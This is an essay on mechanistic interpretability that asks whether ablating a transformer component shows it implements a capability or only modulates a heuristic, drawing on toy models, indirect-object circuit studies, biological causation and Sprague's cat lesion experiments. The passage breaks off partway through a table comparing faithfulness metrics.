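# What ablation results show about circuits: implementing a capability or modulating heuristics

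## Ablation, circuits and the inference from damage to function

Ablation means removing part of a neural network and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe how researchers usually use the change in performance to infer how far a task depends on the removed component. Researchers often also conclude that the component performs the task.

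Long before neural networks existed, neurologists were inferring the function of a brain area from what goes wrong when it is missing. The psychologist Richard Gregory objected to this inference with the example of a radio. Removing a part may make the radio howl, he explains in an interview for Web of Stories, but that does not make the part a howl suppressor. The radio without it is a different machine, in which every other part works under new conditions.

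Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested ablation on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early video game console, disabled its transistors one at a time, and checked whether three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to infer from this that there is a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple functions such as addition and are not specific to any one game.

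### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what follows as a series of additions to a running list of numbers at each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

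Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the ones before it, called its attention pattern. It then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream at the current one. When a token receives a large weight, researchers say the head "attends to" it. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the contents of the stream at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

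After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token the model could produce next. A higher logit means a more probable token. Much of the research in this area tracks the margin, or logit difference:

margin = logit of the right answer − logit of the main wrong answer

The stream is a sum, so each component adds its own amount to the margin, apart from a rescaling step just before the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component that subtracts one point from any name that has occurred twice. If John has occurred twice and the right answer is Mary, this component adds one point to the margin even though it writes nothing about Mary.

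### Removing a component, or swapping its output

To ablate a component, a researcher overwrites its output while the model runs. Suppose the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and the component is one MLP layer.

| Method | What replaces the layer's output | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros | The layer adds nothing to the stream |
| Mean ablation | The layer's average output over a reference set of inputs | The layer adds what it adds to a typical sentence |
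| Resample ablation | The layer's output on a different input | The layer adds what it added for "The Louvre is in" |

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and measuring how the output changes. Resample ablation, also called noising, is activation patching in one direction. Researchers copy an activation from a "corrupted" prompt (the Louvre) into the run on a "clean" one (the Colosseum) and check whether the model still answers "Rome". Denoising is the other direction, where they copy a Colosseum activation into the Louvre run and check whether this restores the answer "Rome".

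Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching between two prompts because it gives more control. The Colosseum run contains the information that the sentence is in English, concerns a particular landmark and states a location. Zeroing a layer may damage any of this information. Patching from the Louvre sentence changes the landmark and keeps the rest the same, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would identify the components that carry information about the language. The result therefore depends on the pair of prompts, and patching does not reveal components that treat both prompts alike.

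### An early circuit claim: indirect object identification

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 12 heads in each layer, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure finds it: list the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Researchers still use this task. For instance, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) compares prompts that the same model gets right and wrong.

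Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes that follows roughly this procedure:

- Duplicate token heads register that John has already appeared. Previous token heads and induction heads reach the same result by another route.
- S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that later heads give to John.
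- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads do the opposite, and lower the score of the name they attend to.
- Backup name mover heads take over the copying when the regular name movers are missing.

To support the claim, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing a head's output with its average over sentences that contained three unrelated names. The replacement kept information about the sentence's grammar but not about which name occurred twice. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the average margin fell from 3.56 to 3.10, 87% of the full model's score.

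Removing heads inside the circuit gave less clear results. Knocking out all the name movers at once reduced the margin by only 5%, which led Wang and colleagues to discover the backup heads. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to test whether the two still behaved alike. The two did when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and model, nearly the size of the original margin. The circuit evidently leaves out some contributions from other parts of the network.

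Wang and colleagues named the name mover heads based on a different kind of experiment from ablation. They took the internal representation of a name, passed it through a head's output weights, and checked whether the same name appeared among the five highest-scoring tokens. It did more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is direct evidence of what these heads write, which ablation could not have provided.

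### Necessity and sufficiency

A component or circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is removed. Noising a component tests whether it is necessary. Denoising tests a more local kind of sufficiency, which is whether restoring that component alone brings the behaviour back. This pairing has become routine. For example, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score other models' answers, labels its patching modes the same way.

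Neither property implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two hypothetical circuits. Suppose an output requires both A and B. Noising either one breaks the output, so each is necessary, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted. Now suppose either A or B is enough. Denoising either one restores the output, but noising A alone has no effect because B still works. The name movers and their backups come close to the second case. Kadem and Zheng point out that common tests of importance assume that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present, an assumption that often fails in real networks.

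Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a patching experiment establishes an average effect over the prompts tested. It does not establish that the patched component is the only route to the behaviour, or that a particular answer would have been different without it.

A component can pass both tests without anyone learning what information it carries. Suppose some component in the Colosseum example signals only that the text is in English. Zeroing it may well stop the model from answering "Rome", which would make the component necessary for the answer even though it contains nothing about Rome or the Colosseum.

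Another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuits, which completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", illustrates a limit of sufficiency tests. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because the value patched in from the clean run already reflects all the clean computation before it. But a later component that merely relayed the neuron's signal would pass the same test. Denoising therefore identifies a point that the answer passes through, which may come later than the point where it was computed.

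### The inference in four premises

To state the argument from damage to function, let C be a component, T a task, and K the capability that T is supposed to measure.

1. Removing C lowers the score on T.
2. The fall is due to the loss of C and not to the way it was removed.
3. The score on T measures K.
4. What C contributes is the computation of K.

Therefore, C implements K.

**Premise 1** is a claim about a measurement. It is false if the score does not fall, or if the apparent fall is only noise. It can also be false when the component matters. When the name movers were removed, for example, their backups made up for most of the loss. A coarse score can also hide a component's effect. Accuracy does not change if the removal shrinks the margin between answers but leaves the same answer first.

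**Premise 2** fails when the replacement value itself does damage. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on a component's average output as a constant. Setting the output to zero then disturbs those layers even if the component carried nothing specific to the task. Different kinds of ablation can therefore give different results for the same component.

**Premise 3** fails when the model can reach its score without the capability. A heuristic, or shortcut, is a simple rule that gives the right answer on many inputs and fails on others that can be identified. A capability here means the ability to produce right answers by a procedure that also works where shortcuts fail.

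One common test of language models, for example, asks whether one sentence entails another. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by using the heuristic of answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. The heuristic gives the wrong answer for "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but does not entail that the actor paid the judge. The first pair is an agreement input, on which the heuristic gives the right answer, and the second is a conflict input, on which it gives the wrong one. On a neutral input, the heuristic does not apply.

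McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set around such conflicts. They counted 2,158 examples in the standard training data that supported the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it, so training did little to discourage relying on it. The four models they trained, including BERT, then state of the art, all scored well on the ordinary test. On the conflict inputs, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Those models are long out of date, but the problem for ablation does not depend on their age. If removing a component lowers the ordinary score, the component may have been supporting the shortcut.

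The indirect-object task has a milder version of this weakness. Discarding the repeated name gives the right answer on every standard sentence but fails if Mary is also mentioned twice. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", Mary's average margin over John fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 small scored John above Mary in 23.4% of cases instead of 0.7%. Adding an extra mention of John instead, as a control, did not hurt performance. The standard score therefore measures how well the model picks out the name that occurs once, which is a narrower ability than understanding who received the drink.

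Ablation gives the least support to **Premise 4**, which can be false even when the other three are true. C might supply something general that many tasks need, like the transistors in the games console. It might also act on a competing process. Suppose a model can work out who paid whom but also has a strong word-overlap rule, and C only weakens that rule. Without C, the model will wrongly answer yes on the conflict pair. The test is fair and the loss of C does cause the score to fall, but the part of the network that works out who paid whom is elsewhere and still intact.

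In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) combined ablation with other evidence to study induction heads. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the score of whatever followed it. The researchers ran more than 50,000 head ablations, which were one of six lines of evidence that induction heads account for most of a model's improvement in prediction as its context grows. They called the evidence strong and causal only for small models without MLP layers, and correlational for large models.

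Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set a more demanding standard for such claims. A researcher writes down the algorithm that the network supposedly follows and matches its variables to parts of the network. The researcher then sets a variable to the value it would have on a different input, makes the corresponding swap in the network, and compares the algorithm's output with the network's. To pass, a component has to change the answer in the way the algorithm predicts, whereas ablation only tests whether the answer gets worse.

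Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable results, and their count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". They argue that ablation in circuit discovery shows a change in behaviour on the prompts tested, whereas researchers usually claim that the circuit is a key cause of the behaviour.

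## Implementing a capability and modulating a heuristic

Premise 4 fails if a component only regulates a shortcut rather than computing the answer. To distinguish these two roles, we need definitions that do not refer to what happens when the component is removed.

An implementing component computes or carries information that determines the right answer. If the right answer were different, the component's activation would also be different, and this would change the model's answer. A modulating component changes how strongly another process affects the output. It may greatly affect the score, but its activation would be the same if the right answer were different.

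"The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge, but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. A component that computes who paid whom therefore has to be in a different state for each sentence, whereas a component that halves the influence of the word-overlap rule on every input is in the same state for both.

Both definitions concern how a component's activation varies from one input to the next. Ablation removes that variation, and the change in the score does not show what the variation was or whether there was any.

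### One computation and one heuristic

A toy model with a single equation is enough to show the problem. Its margin, which is positive when the model answers correctly, is

M = c + s·h·(1 − g)

Here c is the evidence from the real computation, which always favours the right answer, and h is the strength of the heuristic. The sign s is +1 on agreement inputs and −1 on conflict inputs. The modulator suppresses the heuristic by a fraction g, so g = 0 leaves the heuristic at full strength and g = 1 removes it completely. Let c = 1, h = 3 and g = 0.9, and suppose half of the test inputs are agreement inputs and half are conflict inputs.

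| Intervention | Margin on agreement inputs | Margin on conflict inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 100% |
| Remove the modulator (g = 0) | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 50% |
| Remove the computation (c = 0) | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | 50% |

Removing either the modulator or the computation lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, and the model fails on the same inputs in both cases. Without the modulator, the computation still adds its one point, but the heuristic outweighs it on conflict inputs. Removing the computation leaves only the weak heuristic, which then determines every answer.

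The match holds for a range of values of c, h and g. The intact model gets conflict inputs right if c is greater than h(1 − g), and removing the modulator makes it fail on them if c is less than h. With h = 3 and g = 0.9, any c between 0.3 and 3 gives the same accuracies. The match also holds for any share of conflict inputs. If they are 10% of the test, both removals lower accuracy to 90%.

The average margin doesn't reliably distinguish the modulator from the computation, because the effect of removing each one depends on the mix of inputs. On the balanced test, the average margin stays at 1 without the modulator and falls to 0 without the computation. If 80% of the inputs are conflict inputs, it starts at 0.82 and falls to −0.8 without the modulator and −0.18 without the computation, so removing the modulator looks more damaging.

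A causal diagram of the model would not distinguish c from g. Geiger and colleagues draw an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first can change the second while all other variables are held fixed at some setting. Both c and g meet this condition for M, so each gets an arrow. They differ in the equation, where c adds to the margin by itself and g only scales something else.

### Two heuristics and no capability

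The ablation in the first model correctly suggested that the network could do the task, but ablation can give the same result in a network that can't.

Suppose a model uses only two heuristics to judge whether film reviews are positive. Heuristic p relies on the last sentence and has strength 2. Heuristic q counts approving words and has strength 3, but a damper reduces this to 1. No part of the model works out what the reviewer thought of the film. On reviews where the heuristics disagree, p happens to be right 80% of the time.

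With the damper, p outweighs q by 2 to 1. The margin is +1 on the 80% of these reviews where p is right and −1 on the other 20%, so accuracy is 80%. Without the damper, q outweighs p by 3 to 2 and accuracy drops to 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This drop is larger than the one either removal caused in the first model, even though this network has no capability to lose. Removing p also leaves q to determine the output, and accuracy is again 20%.

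The damper does contribute a useful preference for p over q, which is the same for every review and reflects a fact about film reviews in general. That preference's value depends entirely on which reviews are in the test. On a set where q is right in 80% of the disagreements, removing the same damper would raise accuracy from 20% to 80%.

### A gate that depends on the answer

A component can be a modulator without turning a heuristic up or down, as a variation on the first model shows.

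With the computation permanently removed (c = 0), the model is still right every time if the gate g is 0 on agreement inputs and 2 on conflict inputs. A gate value of 2 makes the factor (1 − g) equal to −1, which reverses the heuristic's contribution. The margin is therefore 3 × 1 = 3 on agreement inputs and −3 × −1 = 3 on conflict inputs. Fixing the gate at 0 changes the margin on conflict inputs to −3 and lowers accuracy to 50%, as before.

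In this case, it is correct to conclude that the gate implements the capability. Setting the gate requires working out whether the heuristic's vote is right. Because there are only two possible answers, knowing the vote and whether it is right is enough to know the answer, so setting the gate amounts to solving the task. The heuristic would score 50% by itself, so the gate accounts for all of the improvement to 100%. The gate still needs the heuristic's vote, because it only determines whether to reverse that vote.

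The S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit are an example from a real network. They work by suppression, reducing attention to whichever name the sentence repeats. If Mary had been the repeated name, they would have reduced attention to Mary. They therefore carry the information that determines the answer.

A gate therefore counts as implementing a capability if its setting tracks the right answer when the heuristic's vote is held fixed, and if the output depends on that setting. Swapping settings between inputs tests this. Copying the gate's setting from a conflict input into an agreement input changes the agreement input's margin from 3 to −3, so the model gives the wrong answer. In the first model, g is 0.9 on every input, so the same swap has no effect.

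Many gates will fall between these two. Suppose a gate chooses correctly between 0 and 2 on 90% of inputs. Accuracy is then 90%, and on a balanced test the gate's setting carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether the heuristic is right, out of the one bit needed to know for certain. The figure falls to about 0.19 bits if the gate chooses correctly on 75% of inputs, and to zero at 50%. The difference between modulating a heuristic and implementing a capability is therefore one of degree, with a constant modulator at zero bits.

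A gate that can only switch the heuristic off, not reverse it, needs another component to produce the right answer on conflict inputs, even if the gate perfectly tracks when the heuristic fails. With c = 0 and g = 1, the margin on these inputs is 0, so the model performs at chance.

A gate may also rely on a shortcut of its own. It might suppress the word-overlap rule whenever a sentence contains the word "by", which would correct the model's answers on many sentences about who paid whom but fail on "The judge by the window paid the actor". The gate's setting carries some information about the right answer, but this does not give the model a capability.

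### Permissive and instructive causes in biology

Biologists make a similar distinction between instructive causes, which direct how something develops, and permissive causes, which only allow it to develop. Calcott's *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes* gives the growth of nerve fibres as an example. Some molecules in the surface that the fibres grow on are permissive because they make the fibres extend without steering them in any particular direction.

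Calcott traces the distinction to research on embryonic induction, in which a signal from one group of cells starts another group on a particular path of development. The signal turned out to be a simple switch, so the complexity of what develops had to come from elsewhere, typically the DNA of the responding cells. Many biologists had concluded that the signal must contain the instructions, because it reliably leads to an elaborate result, including an entire nervous system with its parts in the right places. Researchers reason the same way when they credit a component with a sophisticated computation because a sophisticated behaviour stops without it.

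The philosopher James Woodward suggested that instructive causes have more causal specificity. *Causal selection in context* (2025) attributes the idea to C. Kenneth Waters. A maximally specific cause can take several states, and each state produces a different effect, or close to it. Woodward's example is a radio with a power switch and a tuning dial. The radio needs both to play a broadcast, but only the dial controls which station plays.

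One way to measure specificity is to set the cause to each of its possible values and calculate how much information its value gives about the effect. For a radio that receives four stations equally well, the dial scores 2 bits when the power is on, enough to pick out one of the four, and the switch scores 1 bit. If the radio is off half the time, the dial's average drops to 1 bit, the same as the switch. The measure therefore depends on the background conditions as well as on the cause.

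Applying this measure to the toy model shows its value and a weakness. Call the two answers A and B, and suppose that each is right half the time and that the heuristic votes for each half the time. Setting the computation to favour A or B determines the model's answer, so the computation scores 1 bit. Setting the modulator to 0 or 0.9 determines whether the heuristic or the computation prevails, but on average it doesn't make either answer more likely, so the modulator scores zero, as it should. Unfortunately, the gate that switches between 0 and 2 also scores zero, even though it carries the whole capability, because reversing a vote is as likely to produce A as B.

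In related work on biology, Calcott argues that an instructive cause is specific for the relation between another cause and its effect, rather than for the effect itself. DNA, for example, determines what a developmental switch will turn on. This account fits the answer-dependent gate better, because once the heuristic's vote is known, the gate's setting fixes the answer and the gate's score rises to 1 bit. It also means that a cause is not secondary just because it acts through another process.

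Even this measure does not settle what role a component plays, because it shows only the effects a researcher could produce by setting the component to various values. For example, setting a normally constant modulator to 2 might reverse the heuristic. To find out whether the component implements anything, the researcher also has to look at the values it takes when the network runs without intervention.

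Philosophers still disagree about the distinction between permissive and instructive causes in biology. In *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, Bourrat (2019) objects that Calcott relies on only one of Woodward's two kinds of specificity. One is how wide a range of effects a cause controls, and the other is how close the relation comes to one cause for each effect. On Bourrat's account, instructive causes are high on both and permissive causes are low on both.

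Calcott replies that a cause can score high on one measure but not the other. DNA has an enormous range of sequences and products, so it scores high on the first measure, but several sequences can give the same product, so it is far from the maximum on the second. He also rejects Bourrat's comparison of permissive causes to background conditions, like the oxygen around a match, and of instructive causes to triggers, like striking it. The signal in embryonic induction is permissive, but it is clearly a trigger. Bourrat disputes these criticisms in *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-one Specificity* (2019).

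Neither of them requires permissive and instructive causes to be separate kinds of causation. The philosopher Kolja Ehrenstein argues that the two are not separate kinds, according to a book review from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. His view is consistent with treating the difference between implementing and modulating as a matter of degree.

### The Sprague effect

A well-known pair of operations on cats showed how a lesion can stop a circuit from working without damaging the circuit itself. Sprague (1966), in *Interaction of cortex and superior colliculus in mediation of visually guided behavior*, removed the cortex from the rear and side of one half of the brain, including the visual areas. The cats could no longer see anything in the opposite half of their visual field. The accepted explanation was that they had lost the cortex that carried out vision there, so the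 blindness was permanent.

Sprague then removed the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain. Each side of the midbrain has a superior colliculus, which helps animals detect objects and turn towards them. After this second operation, the cats again responded to objects in the blind half of the visual field. Cutting the fibres that connect the two colliculi had the same effect.

Sprague concluded that the colliculus on the damaged side had remained able to guide vision. In his account, inhibition from the opposite side had shut it down once the cortex was gone. Dakos, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia*, describe this as an imbalance. The cortex normally supplies excitation that offsets the inhibition, and without that excitation, the inhibition suppresses the colliculus.

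The corresponding experiment on the toy model removes the modulator and then the heuristic. On conflict inputs, the margin falls from 0.7 to −2 and then recovers to 1. If the experiment removes the computation first instead of the modulator, the margin falls from 0.7 to −0.3 and then rises only to 0, which leaves the model at chance. The comparison with the cats is inexact because the inhibition in their brains blocked a response rather than promoting a wrong one. In both cases, though, the second removal can restore the behaviour only if the first left intact something that can produce it.

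The visual cortex does more than modulate the midbrain. Sprague concluded that both guide visual behaviour and strongly affect each other. A structure can process visual information itself and also keep another structure working, and the loss of either contribution will show up as poor vision.

Later experiments supported Sprague's conclusion that the surviving circuit was being suppressed, but corrected his account of where the inhibition came from. *Seeing without a Scene*, a review of neurological research on vision, describes an experiment with ibotenic acid, which kills nerve cells but spares the fibres that pass between them. Killing the cells in the opposite colliculus did not restore vision. The inhibition apparently comes from the substantia nigra, a deeper structure whose fibres cross to the other side through the colliculus. Sprague had cut these fibres when he removed the whole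 colliculus in his second lesion.

*Disinhibition of the superior colliculus restores orienting to visual stimuli* (1997) reports a more direct test, in which researchers injected the colliculus on the damaged side with a drug that blocks inhibitory signals. Three of eight cats turned towards objects in the blind field again for several hours. This supports suppression as a cause of the blindness, but the other five cats did not recover, and destroying cells that inhibit the colliculus from its own side had not helped.

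*Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield* (2002) used cooling to switch off small areas of the brain temporarily. Cooling one region of the opposite cortex restored almost normal orienting in two cats, while cooling a neighbouring region had no effect. Cooling the upper layers of the opposite colliculus also worked in a third cat, a result that is hard to reconcile with the ibotenic acid result. The samples are tiny, but recovery that comes and goes with temperature is difficult to explain unless the circuit was already there.

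Slower recoveries are more ambiguous. Dakos and colleagues restored vision in three cats without a second lesion by presenting lights and sounds together in the blind field every day. After seven weeks, the cats responded to single lights with about 90% accuracy on both sides. The researchers suggest that the training may have released a suppressed circuit, but the cats' brains could also have learned something new in that time. Retraining a network after an ablation creates the same ambiguity.

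*Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input* (Katz, Yu and Krauzlis, 2026) reports an experiment on monkeys with the opposite result to Sprague's. Temporarily inactivating the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex, reduced visual responses in the colliculus on the same side by 98%, from an average of 43.3 spikes per second to 0.8. All 115 visually responsive neurons showed a significant drop. Bursts of activity linked to eye movements hardly changed, so the neurons could still fire normally. Silencing the opposite colliculus as well did not restore the visual responses.

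The study concludes that in monkeys, visual signals reach the colliculus through the cortex, and that removing the relay cuts them off. In this report's terms, the relay implements a capability because it carries the information. The study is a preprint with two animals, and it measured neural activity, whereas the cat studies measured behaviour.

More generally, a second removal that fails to restore anything may have missed the source of the suppression, as happened when researchers killed the cells of the cat's colliculus but left the crossing fibres intact. The monkey result is more convincing because other evidence supports it. For example, inactivating the visual cortex directly also reduced the responses, especially where the affected part of the visual field overlapped with the image.

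This kind of suppression does not require an earlier injury. *Paradoxical Facilitation of Attention in Healthy Humans* (Fecteau, Pascual-Leone and Théoret, 2006) describes studies in which briefly disrupting part of the brain with magnetic pulses improved attention in some healthy people. *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuospatial function* reviews attempts to use the effect to treat patients with brain damage, and discusses what it means for inferring function from lesions.

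### Whether a modulator is part of the mechanism

One objection is that the distinction is artificial. If a network answers correctly because it suppresses a misleading heuristic, its mechanism has at least two parts, and the modulator is one of them. On this view, a researcher who finds the modulator by ablation has correctly identified part of how the network does the task.

The philosopher Carl Craver's criterion of mutual manipulability gives this objection some support. Under this criterion, a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. Ablation tests the first condition. To test the second, a researcher could start or stop the behaviour, for instance by varying whether the inputs call for it, and see whether the part responds. A modulator that stays at 0.9 whatever the network is doing fails the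 second condition and looks more like a background condition, while one that becomes active whenever the heuristic does would meet both.

The objection is correct that a modulator can belong to the mechanism, but this is a weak claim, and philosophers disagree about what belonging requires. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that the existing standards for causes, parts and levels are too undeveloped to exclude explanations that everyone would regard as inadequate. Inferring from ablation that a component implements the capability requires more than showing that it belongs to the mechanism. A part can belong without implementing the capability, just as the embryonic signal belongs to the process of development without containing the plan of the body.

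A harder version of the objection starts from the definition of a capability as a procedure that also works where shortcuts fail. Without the modulator, the toy model's network fails on conflict inputs, which are the inputs that distinguish a capability from a shortcut. Arguably, then, the network has lost the capability, and the modulator was part of it.

The reply is that the computation still runs without the modulator, but the heuristic can now override it. The computation adds its one point to the margin on every input, including those where the heuristic outweighs it. On neutral inputs, where s = 0, the network still answers correctly with a margin of 1. Removing the heuristic as well would restore correct answers on every input without any new learning. None of this is true if the computation itself is removed. The reply depends on the network having such a computation. The film-review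 model has none, so removing q after the damper would only restore the 80% accuracy of heuristic p.

How much the distinction matters depends partly on what someone wants to do with the network. *Causal selection in context* argues similarly that practical interests help decide which causes people single out in explanations generally, even though properties such as specificity belong to the causes themselves. An engineer deleting parts to shrink a model has to keep both the modulator and the computation, since losing either halves accuracy on the balanced test. A researcher who wants to know how the network computes the answer, or to predict its behavior on inputs where the heuristic never applies, would learn very little from studying the modulator.

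## How the choice of ablation and score changes the result

Premise 2 is that the score falls because the component is gone, not because of how the researcher removed it. This is hard to guarantee because every ablation replaces the component's output with another value, which later layers process like any other.

### What each replacement leaves in place

A component's output has a constant part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean and resample ablation keep the constant part. Optimal ablation, a newer method, replaces the output with the fixed value that reduces the model's performance least.

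| Method | What later layers still receive | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing from the component | Does the network need any output from this component, even a constant one? |
| Mean | What the component's outputs have in common across the reference inputs | Does it matter how the output varies across these inputs? |
| Resample | The common part, plus details of another input | Does the model's answer change if the component carries another input's information? |
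| Optimal | The fixed value that does the least harm | How well could the rest of the network do if this component carried no information about the input? |

The choice of ablation matters a great deal for modulators. If a modulator has the same output on every input, as in the toy model, mean and resample ablation replace that output with itself, so the score doesn't change. Only zero ablation lowers the score, and a researcher who uses no other method may conclude that the modulator computes the answer.

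An informal experiment from 2026 found a large disagreement of this kind in a real model. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activations into features, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One feature became active when a word or phrase appeared for the second time, and the researcher looked for the attention head that drove it. Setting one head's output to zero reduced the feature's activation by 57%, which seemed to show that this head drove the feature, but replacing the same output with its mean raised the activation by 7%.

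One explanation is that the feature depended on the head's usual output but not on anything specific to the input. The result could also mean that many heads each contribute a little, or that other heads can take over. The two methods sometimes agree. Removing a different head reduced another feature by about 30% under both. The experiment covered one layer of one model and did not include resample ablation, and the effect sizes come from a single run, so it is better evidence that such reversals happen than of how common they are.

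### Deletion, spoofing and optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the effect of false information in the replacement value. This false information can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can conflict with the output of other components in a combination that never arose in training.

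Suppose a model relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information were missing, the model should give each answer a probability of 50%. The loss would then be about 0.69, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the ablated model's probabilities are from the intact model's. If the researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, so the difference in loss is due to spoofing.

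Optimal ablation aims to keep spoofing to a minimum. It replaces the component's output with the constant a* that minimises the expected loss:

a* = arg min over a of E[ L( M(X; a), M(X) ) ]

Here X is an input from the task, M(X) is the intact model's output, and M(X; a) is the model's output when the component is fixed at a. L is the loss and E is the average over inputs. There is no general formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

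No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than a*, the constant used in optimal ablation. Resample ablation, for example, draws a random value, so its expected loss is an average over the values it might draw, and that average can't be lower than the loss from the best single value. Since a* also tells the model nothing about the input, any loss beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

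Li and Janson applied these methods to all 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They also tried counterfactual ablation, a form of resampling that uses the same sentence with different names.

| Method | Average loss per component | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's (median component) | Agreement with counterfactual ablation on the ranking of components |
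|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, the replacement value caused about two-thirds of the damage under mean ablation and almost nine-tenths under zero ablation. The methods also produce different rankings of which components matter most. The last column gives rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order, and zero ablation has a correlation of only 0.590.

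Mean ablation is justified if the rest of the network responds linearly to the component and the loss is squared error, because the mean is then the optimal constant to replace the component's output with. Real networks are far from linear, so the mean can be an arbitrarily bad choice.

Optimal ablation can still leave some spoofing, because a component that always carries strong and exact information may have no neutral value. Li and Janson also acknowledge that the optimal constant could activate mechanisms that the intact model does not normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity.

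For a modulator with a constant output, a* is that output, and the loss is zero. If the output varies with the input, fixing it at any constant may hurt performance. Optimal ablation can show that the lost variation mattered, but not whether it carried information about the right answer or only about the strength of a heuristic.

### One circuit, many scores

The replacement value is only one of the choices that researchers make. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six:

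- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to remove whole components, single connections or complete paths from input to output
- what value to put in their place
- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

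Removing a whole head changes what every later component receives from it, whereas removing a connection changes only what one component receives. Wang and colleagues described their indirect-object circuit in terms of connections but tested it by removing the heads outside it, so the heads inside could still influence one another through connections that were not part of the circuit.

In the test by Wang and colleagues, the circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's margin, a score called faithfulness. Miller and colleagues removed connections instead, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, which best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it. Their median score was well over 100%, and the average was close to 150%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the test had removed something that was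 lowering the margin.

Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak had found in a four-layer transformer without MLP layers. The circuit predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. The original test replaced the output of the heads outside the circuit, at all positions, with values from another prompt. The circuit ranked the correct name first on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model, which looks like a close match.

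| Change to the test | Indirect-object circuit | Docstring circuit |
|---|---|---|
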